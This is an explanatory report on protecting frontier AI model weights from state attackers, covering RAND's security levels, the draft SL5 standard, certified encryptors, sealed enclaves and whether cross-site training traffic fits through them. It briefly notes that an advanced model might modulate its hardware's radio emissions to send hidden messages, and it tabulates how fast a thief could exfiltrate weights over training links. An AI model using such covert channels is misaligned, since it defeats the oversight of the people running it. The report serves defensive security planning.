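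Suppose a network has 500,000 users at 2,000 sites, or 250 per site, and each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a leaker in a given year. Assume that a leaker takes everything they can open. If n people can open a document, the chance that it leaks that year is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Who can open the document | People | Chance that it leaks in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on the network | 500,000 | 99% |
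| One user in 100 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Staff at one sealed site | 250 | 0.25% |

Every row has the same number of leakers, about five a year across the whole network, and only the amount each one can take changes. The same applies to malicious software that spreads over a network.

An encrypted network can match the bottom row by restricting a document to 250 named people. But that restriction depends on software, which an administrator can misconfigure or an intruder can change, whereas no change of settings lets someone elsewhere reach a sealed site's files. An air gap therefore protects better against access-control mistakes, but it doesn't protect against the 250 people inside.

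Wide access was also deliberate. Takai and Ferguson traced it to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which exposed how poorly agencies shared information, and they did not want to return to separate stores. An analyst in Iraq may need a report written in Kabul, and nobody can always predict which one. Sealing the sites would have prevented most of Manning's leak, but it would also have kept useful reports from thousands of other analysts. The case for sealing is much stronger when only one site's staff need the secret, because nobody elsewhere would lose information they need.

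## What the proposals for frontier AI labs choose

The draft SL5 Standard of March 2026, the most detailed public proposal for protecting AI companies from state attackers, confines each set of computers that handles model weights to a single site and joins the rest of the company's sensitive network with encrypted links. A company can plausibly seal the weights inside one site because very few people need to copy them, though thousands may use the model. Research ideas can't be confined this way because staff in several offices have to share them.

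### RAND's five levels

The term SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how easily five classes of attacker could use each one. It then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level before.

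| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights where practical |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
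| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the weights completely |

At Level 5, a company can isolate the weights in two ways. It can keep them on a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes a month in total, so a one-terabyte file would take at least 20 months to leak. Or it can keep them in sealed hardware that runs and fine-tunes the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024. RAND expected companies to train models on the isolated network and serve customers from the sealed devices.

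For models with less than 12 terabytes of weights, the 50-gigabyte monthly limit is looser than the cap RAND suggested for Level 4, which is about 5 percent of the weights' size in network output per year. Fifty gigabytes a month is 600 gigabytes a year, or 5 percent of 12 terabytes. Level 5 includes all the Level 4 measures, so these smaller models would still have to meet the stricter Level 4 cap.

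RAND concluded that no company could yet reach Level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore a compromise between expert opinions, and there is no public test of them against a real state operation.

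### One network over several sites

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard for a task force that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The draft concentrates on preparations that take years, such as work on buildings and chips. It is designed against something like an attack by 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that does not commit their companies to the standard.

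The draft's main example is a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. In 2024, RAND assumed that customers would need to reach the models online, and such access makes isolation much harder. The draft can forbid all outside connections because it covers only development, training and internal use.

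The network can still include several data centres and a remote office, for example in San Francisco, so it is an encrypted network like SIPRNet, although the draft calls it air-gapped. Nobody may work alone in a room with access to the network. Every such room must follow construction rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities, with radio shielding and normally no windows.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two inline network encryptors in series at each site's boundary. The encryptors must come from different manufacturers, in line with NSA's Rule of Two.

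### What FIPS 140-3 Level 3 adds

Both encryptors must use cryptographic modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart issues the certificate.

The standard has four levels, unrelated to RAND's five. Level 1 mainly requires approved algorithms that work correctly. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show if someone has tampered with the module. At Level 3, the module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover, and operators must identify themselves individually. Level 4 requires protection meant to detect an intrusion into the module from any direction.

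*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that the FIPS 140-3 standard was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. It reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist physical attack by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. RAND had asked for its sealed devices to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but the standard only goes up to Level 4.

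That gap matters more for sealed devices that hold model weights than for an encryptor in a guarded room. An attacker with access to the fibre can't open the encryptor's case, but can send packets to its outward port and look for a flaw in its network software. FIPS validation is a weak guide to that risk because it checks a module against a list of requirements and does not search the whole product for unknown flaws.

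### Who can buy Type 1 or use CSfC

Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and say it may be preferable if the government will cooperate. NSA's examination supports that ranking because it covers the whole device, not just its cryptographic module. The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers it describes.

According to the draft, the government and its contractors can get Type 1 equipment. Some AI companies are government contractors, but a contract to supply a chatbot to an agency would probably not entitle a company to use NSA's encryptors on its own commercial cluster. The devices also need keys and a custodian. In practice, the company would need a government sponsor for that use.

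A company protecting only its own trade secrets faces a similar restriction with CSfC, because it has no national security data and no authorising official to accept the risk. It can still buy the listed products, which are commercial, and follow the published design.

| Equipment | Who can use it | Option for a company without a government sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 encryptors | Government and its contractors | None |
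| Registered CSfC system | Customers protecting national security data | Copy the design, without NSA registration |
| Encryptors validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Any buyer, subject to export rules | Buy them directly |

The draft uses CSfC's two layers of encryption, but a company that follows the draft does not get NSA's acceptance of the design's risk. A careful company would also copy other CSfC rules, such as using separate management workstations for the two encryptors and physically protecting the cable between them.

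### Sealed enclaves for the weights

The draft places what it calls Weight Enclaves inside the wider network. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings happen there because they need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

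Hardware enforces the limit, so even an intruder who secretly controlled every computer in the enclave could not send the weights out any faster. The limit protects the weights only if they are much larger than the answers and results that staff need to get out. The draft requires a company to use other controls if that stops being true. It does not set a figure for the limit.

The draft suggests ways to use less of the allowance. An enclave can remove a model's working notes from its answers before sending them, or combine the results of many experiments into one summary. The best model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave could run it.

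| Asset | Where the draft keeps it | How it moves between sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the protected models | Enclave at a single facility | On encrypted drives |
| Research code, results and model outputs | Wider network across several sites | Through at least two encryptors in series |
| Data from outside | Separate staging area | Into the network only after screening |

A model's answers can leave an enclave for the wider network and then travel to another site, so the enclave does not strictly have a physical air gap. But if the limit on outgoing data is low enough, the effect for the weights is close to that of an air gap.

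The draft requires enclave traffic that leaves the secure zone to run through a guarded cable, even if it is encrypted. This is hard to apply as written, because a company would need a guarded cable all the way from its data centre to San Francisco before a researcher there could receive an answer from the model. The rule is probably meant for buildings on one campus, since the draft elsewhere describes guarded cables as a measure for nearby connections.

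The draft also requires the enclaves to have shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason it gives is that an advanced model might itself vary its hardware's emissions to send hidden messages.

### The question the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that even several encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state, so they propose keeping weights off such links for now. They accept that this may rule out training one model across several sites. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at separate sites that exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They ask for evidence that links can be made safe enough and for better ways to train without them.

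The draft sets looser rules for everything except the weights. It counts research, software and model outputs as critical assets but lets them cross the same kind of link, so a state that could get through both encryptors could read them all. Treating the weights differently makes sense if losing them would be much worse than losing part of the research, but then the draft should specify how much research a company can tolerate losing.

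Using two encryptors at each end also makes a link less reliable, because a failure in any of them should block traffic. If each encryptor is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, a link with one at each end is down about 0.2 percent of the time, and a link with two at each end about 0.4 percent. The draft lists backup arrangements for such failures as another open question.

### Designs for running models, and advice for data centres

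RAND's 2026 design addresses a narrower problem, running a model that a company has already trained. It divides the data centre into partitions, uses data diodes, and relies on mathematical proof for the most important components and for the protocols between partitions. RAND says companies can build such a centre now with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND was much more pessimistic about Level 5 as a whole.

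The narrower purpose helps explain the difference. An emergency service that needs a dependable model might accept fixed software and restricted access, but researchers who change their training code every day could not work that way. The design therefore does not show that a Level 5 training cluster is possible today.

Other recent advice is mostly about security inside the data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined widely used security standards and found that none was designed for training frontier models. Many of their controls focus on traffic entering and leaving a building, but most of a training cluster's traffic runs between its own chips, often too fast to inspect. That traffic never passes through an encryptor or diode at the boundary.

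The foundation also recommends strict access controls wherever companies store checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that let a run resume after a fault. Checkpoints are portable, and a thief can take one before the run finishes. The foundation also wants companies to isolate the management network, which controls firmware and can switch machines on and off, because an intruder there could take over the whole cluster. Both a sealed site and an encrypted network need these measures.

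NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft released in July, addresses the same problem by drawing on the experience of supercomputer centres, whose architecture AI data centres have largely inherited. It analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the federal government require incident reporting from relevant data centres, map their supply chains, and make rules to discourage Chinese components. These measures would help against tampered equipment on either kind of network.

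### What the companies say they do

AI companies publish little about how they protect their networks. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, and requiring two people to authorise access to them. It aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers. A year earlier, OpenAI had called on the industry to develop several protections, including network isolation that would let AI systems work offline.

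Anthropic has also published a paper on principles for confidential inference, which uses protected hardware to keep users' data, the model's weights, or both secret while the model runs. The paper explains how to design such a service, but it does not show that all of Anthropic's models run this way.

Everyday practice may be well behind these plans. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. A company that stores weights this way does not meet even RAND's Level 2.

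None of this shows how the companies protect the links between their data centres. A company that rents from AWS gets the encryption AWS applies between its own buildings, but AWS also runs the machines at both ends. Companies have good reasons to keep such details from attackers, so their silence is only weak evidence that the links are well or poorly protected.

### Whether isolation slows research too much

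The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed most about measures that would slow work down. Some said a company could never secure its model weights unless it restricted access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or impossible. Some thought a company could limit outbound data with little inconvenience, while others thought this would severely harm legitimate work without stopping thieves.

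RAND proposes that most researchers query or fine-tune the model through an interface that never shows them the weights. But RAND admits that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access, so some of the people who most need the weights would have to change how they work.

Thiergart and colleagues propose dividing the work between the wider network and enclaves. Researchers can test unreviewed code quickly on the wider network, in confined environments away from the weights. Inside an enclave, all code must be tested and signed before it runs, and nobody may program interactively. If each approval took a day, a study of the model's internals that needed 20 small corrections would take four working weeks instead of perhaps an afternoon.

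They also propose to prepare now and impose the full restrictions only when a model is dangerous or valuable enough. This reduces the cost, but a company still has to pay for the buildings years in advance without knowing whether it will use them. Dividing the work is the better reply, because most experiments don't need the best model's weights. But it does little for safety researchers who study that model's internals, and Thiergart and colleagues make no exception for them.

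### Large files and small ideas

The large size of model weights helps a defender. A company can keep a few copies, count them and notice when terabytes start to move. A model's design is much smaller, and many more people need to know it. RAND points out that an engineer can leave the building with it memorized.

Research ideas can be smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important ones can be explained in a few sentences. Under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, three kilobytes of text would get out in less than a fifth of a second, so a cap that protects the weights would not stop a training trick from leaking. The specialists Brass-Gershovich's team consulted worried most about people, including employees who give something away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Internal AI assistants are a newer risk, because an assistant that can search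 all of a company's code may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't permitted to see it.

A stolen training method can also be worth more than a stolen model, because it can improve every later model the thief trains. The thief would need chips and engineers to benefit from the method, but could use stolen weights at once. By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

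Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, so that no single employee knows every important idea. At their highest level, facilities would be isolated, travel would be limited, researchers might have to live on site, and nobody would belong to more than one compartment. They acknowledge that compartmentalizing is especially hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

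Their top level is therefore stricter about ideas than the SL5 draft, which lets research cross encrypted links. Isolation would make it harder to steal a whole code library from abroad, but it would not stop a researcher from describing the library's best technique to an outsider. For ideas that several offices need, the draft's encrypted network with strict compartments is the more practical choice. Full isolation makes more sense for the few ideas that a small team can develop and use at one site.

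## Whether a training run fits through the encryptors

The SL5 draft keeps weights inside single sites, which may rule out training one model across several. A company that rejected that rule would still need encryptors fast enough to carry the training traffic between sites. Whether they are fast enough depends mostly on how often the sites exchange updates.

### Where the traffic goes

Most of a training run's traffic never reaches the edge of the site. Chips in a cluster constantly swap partial results, and ordinary methods assume delays of a few microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second between devices, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a network that joins 134,000 chips at up to 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second for each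 chip. Google keeps this network separate from the one that leads to storage and the outside world. A boundary encryptor does not handle the traffic between chips, which Thiergart and colleagues want the chips themselves to encrypt.

Whether traffic between buildings needs an encryptor depends on whether it leaves the guarded site. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips "inevitably spans" several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). If one guarded fence encloses them all, the cables between them are internal wiring. But companies now also connect campuses in different states, and that traffic does leave the site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

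Researchers' traffic, by contrast, is light. They send code and read results, and the military base in the earlier example needed only 2 gigabits per second for 2,000 people. Training data can be much bulkier. Koley and Singh calculate that transferring a petabyte at 100 gigabits per second takes 22 hours. But the data only has to travel into the site, so a company can use a one-way link or carry it in on drives. Encryptor speed is therefore a serious problem only for a run split across separate sites.

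### How fast the encryptors are

Manufacturers often quote an "aggregate" speed, which adds both directions together. Viasat's *KG-255X HAIPE and EDE-CIS Encryptor* lists an aggregate speed of 2 gigabits per second, so the device can send only 1 gigabit per second while receiving at the same rate.

| Type 1 encryptor | Speed in each direction | What it encrypts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KG-255X | 1 Gb/s | Internet packets or Ethernet frames |
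| TACLANE-10G | 10 Gb/s | Internet packets or Ethernet frames |
| TACLANE-ES10 | 10 Gb/s | Ethernet frames |
| KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | Ethernet frames |
| TACLANE-ES400 (certification unconfirmed) | 400 Gb/s | Ethernet frames |

The KG-142, another Viasat product, is the fastest encryptor with a certification that outsiders can confirm. NATO's catalogue entry, *KG-142*, lists it as NSA-certified for information up to Top Secret. General Dynamics Mission Systems advertises a faster one, the ES400. The company's *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) announced that 100-gigabit and 400-gigabit models would soon follow the ES10. Its *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* page now lists both, and one chassis holds two modules, for a total of up to 800 gigabits per second. But the page does not describe either model as certified, and the company's operator course covers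 only the ES10 and the 100-gigabit model.

The fastest devices all encrypt Ethernet frames. HAIPEs encrypt internet packets, and the fastest of them, according to its maker, is the 10-gigabit *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*. Their lower speed matters little to an AI company, because it would connect its campuses with its own fibre or a leased wavelength, and Ethernet encryption works on both.

Commercial equipment is easier to find at these speeds. Several router and switch makers sell 400-gigabit ports that encrypt with MACsec. A company following the SL5 draft would still have to check that a product was validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 at that speed, and then find a match from a second manufacturer, because the slower of two chained encryptors limits the speed of the link.

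### What companies are building between campuses

AI companies are planning links far faster than any single encryptor. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned to connect its main AI regions at more than 300 terabits per second, with room to grow past 10 petabits per second. Microsoft has not published those figures, though one of its managers describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

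WhiteFiber, a cloud company, has been more open about the measurements from its smaller project. It sent 111.2 terabits per second between two groups of chips 83 kilometres apart, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. StorageReview also reports that Nvidia and Oracle trained a language model across about 1,000 kilometres while keeping more than 96 percent of the expected speed-up.

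Encrypting 300 terabits per second with 100-gigabit devices would take 3,000 parallel links, or 12,000 encryptors with two in series at each end of every link. With one 400-gigabit Type 1 module at each end, it would take 1,500 modules. Either number is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips at those campuses, so the purchase is conceivable, but it would be a very large order for a product that governments usually buy a few at a time.

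### One trillion parameters

To estimate how much data the links must carry, take a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, which is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. When training is split across two sites, each site usually has a full copy of the model and works on different data. At every step, each site calculates a correction for every parameter. The sites then average their corrections and apply the result before starting the next step.

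If a step takes ten seconds, sending 16 terabits in each direction per step requires 1.6 terabits per second each way. At 10 gigabits per second per link, that takes 160 links and, with two encryptors in series at each end of a link, 640 encryptors. At 100 gigabits per second, it takes 16 links and 64 encryptors.

That is a minimum, because it assumes the exchange can run in the background during the whole step. If the chips had to wait for it, they would be idle half the time. To cut the wait to a tenth of a second, the link would have to carry 160 terabits per second. This may be partly why companies plan for hundreds of terabits.

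Distance adds a delay that no encryptor or extra fibre can remove. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts the round trip between the US coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in glass. One such delay barely slows a ten-second training step, but it makes methods that exchange data many times within a step impractical.

At the other extreme, sites that exchanged one copy a day would average 185 megabits per second. The slowest encryptor in the table could carry that, and a courier could also deliver the copy each day.

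### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps and ends with its own weights, θₘ.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its update, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their updates and use the average to move the shared weights.
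5. They all start again from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 10. After H steps, one site has lowered it to 9.0 and the other to 9.4, so their updates are 1.0 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, and both sites continue from 9.2. The real method also adds momentum, which carries over some movement from earlier rounds. The sites exchange one update every H steps instead of every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of H.

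*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest version, which divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step. Every part of the model crosses the link once in 24 steps, and traffic on the link stays even. The chips keep working while a fragment travels, and if a site slows down or fails, the run continues without it.

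In a simulation of two data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 90 percent of the time required 104 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 1.7 with the new method. The second figure looks optimistic, since sending 5 billion 16-bit values every 24 seconds takes about 3.3 gigabits per second. Even at 3.3, the saving is more than thirtyfold.

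The updates can also be smaller. When Douillard and colleagues cut each value from 16 bits to 4, a standard measure of the model's error rose by only 0.09 percent, but at 2 bits it rose by 32 percent. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) looked for the minimum number of bits in simulations of a long-distance fibre. A very small model trained to completion needed 5 bits per value, while a 70-million-parameter language model early in its training needed only 1. Nobody has measured what a large model needs late in training.

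For the trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, these methods give the results below. The box counts again assume two encryptors in series at each end.

| What crosses, and how often | Average rate | Boxes at 10 Gb/s | Boxes at 100 Gb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit updates, every step | 1.6 Tb/s | 640 | 64 |
| 16-bit updates, every 24 steps | 67 Gb/s | 28 | 4 |
| 4-bit updates, every 24 steps | 17 Gb/s | 8 | 4 |
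| 16-bit updates, once a day | 185 Mb/s | 4 | 4 |

A single certified link could carry the run's traffic if exchanges happened once every 24 steps. Padding that traffic to a constant rate wouldn't change this, as long as the rate stayed within the encryptors' limit.

Reddy's results suggest that encryption suits this kind of training in two other respects. The small model lost little when a site missed 2 percent of its exchanges, so a short outage would not ruin a run. Errors in the scale factors, which Reddy's format shares across each block of 32 values to save space, were much worse. A language model's training collapsed when one bit in a million of those factors arrived wrong. An encryptor that checks every packet would discard the damaged ones, so the run would miss an update instead of collapsing.

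### How much quality it costs

Results so far are good for short gaps between exchanges and worse for long ones. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with the ordinary method and with their own. At the largest size, their method averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

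They also spread a 12-billion-parameter run over eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States, and it went about as fast as the same run inside one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though they call that comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved bandwidth for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts those links at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which a 10-gigabit encryptor can carry.

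Longer gaps between exchanges do more damage because the sites' copies of the model drift apart, and the average of several very different updates may suit none of them, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), three supercomputers trained a small model together and exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. Its perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so the jointly trained model was clearly worse.

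Fine-tuning can suffer too. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the gaps during training. With eight groups of chips, it nearly matched ordinary training on the usual measure of error but scored 4.25 points lower on an instruction-following test.

None of these experiments exchanged updates nearly as rarely as once a day, which is every 8,640 steps if each step takes ten seconds. Carrying the updates on drives by car would also delay them. An update that spent ten hours on the road would arrive 3,600 steps out of date, while Google's method allows for a delay of about two steps. An encryptor could easily handle one exchange a day, but there is little reason to think the model would train well.

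The draft's suggestion of daily exchanges by courier concerns reinforcement learning, which tolerates slow connections between sites better. Many of the chips used in reinforcement learning only produce attempts at a task, so a second site can receive fresh weights and send back mostly text. *TensorHub* (2026) describes such an arrangement between two data centres, with a 200-gigabit connection for each machine. Each chip waited 7.8 seconds when every chip fetched its own weights across the link. When one copy crossed and the chips at the far end shared it, only the first two waited, for 2.5 seconds.

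Scale is the main uncertainty. The largest model in Google's quality comparison had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the example. Encouragingly, Douillard and colleagues found that their method improved relative to ordinary training as models grew. But the leading companies don't publish how they train across sites, and the capacity they are building suggests they still want the option of frequent exchanges.

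US nuclear weapons laboratories have already trained models jointly on classified machines. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes how Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos first practised on public documents, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. They then moved the system to larger classified computers, including El Capitan, and trained on data spread across all three laboratories. The machines are in different states, so the traffic almost certainly passes through approved encryptors. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model is about 130 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under two minutes.

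Those laboratories took the opposite approach to the one in the SL5 draft: they kept the data in place and moved the weights, because they most needed to protect the data. Their example offers little reassurance to an AI company that worries most about its weights.

### The same link in a thief's hands

A link fast enough for a training run is also fast enough for stealing the model. An intruder on the red side of the network can send the weights over the link, and the encryptor will encrypt them like any other traffic.

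| Speed available to the thief | 2 terabytes (16 bits per parameter) | 500 gigabytes (4 bits per parameter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 185 Mb/s | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |

The right-hand column allows for compression. Companies often run finished models at about four bits per parameter with little loss of quality, and a thief can compress a model the same way before sending it. A thief with chips might accept a more damaged copy and repair it with further training. Anyone setting a limit on outgoing data should therefore use the size of the smallest useful copy, not the size of the file on disk.

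A limit of this kind can't coexist with joint training. An update has one value for every parameter, just as the weights do. If a link can carry a full update in time T, it can carry the weights in

t = T × (bits per parameter in the stolen copy ÷ bits per value in the update)

A link just fast enough to send 4-bit updates every four minutes would let a thief copy out the 16-bit weights in 16 minutes, or a 4-bit version in four. If the updates were compressed further, a company could choose a slower link, but the thief would still need only a few times as long as one normal exchange of updates.

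Monitoring would not help much either. A run that exchanges 16-bit updates every 24 steps sends about 720 terabytes a day in each direction, so a thief who spread the 2 terabytes over a day would add less than 0.3 percent. Large transfers would not look odd, because Google's system already makes them. When a group of chips joins or recovers from a long failure, another group sends it the weights and the optimiser's records, which together are about three times the size of the model.

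An encryptor sends traffic only to its partner at the other site, so a thief who sends the weights over the link still has to get them out of that site. This gives some protection if both sites are equally well guarded. But every site in a joint run already has a full copy of the model, so a thief can ignore the link and attack the weakest site. A second campus doubles the number of places where the company has to keep intruders and dishonest staff away from the weights.

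A cluster that doesn't share a training run with another cluster can manage with a very slow outbound link. One megabit per second is 10.8 gigabytes a day. For 500 researchers, that is about 22 megabytes each, or more than three million words, far more than anyone can read in a day. AI systems working for those researchers could produce more than the link can carry. If they wrote ten billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, the text would come to 40 gigabytes, and the company would have to compress it heavily or keep most of it inside the cluster.
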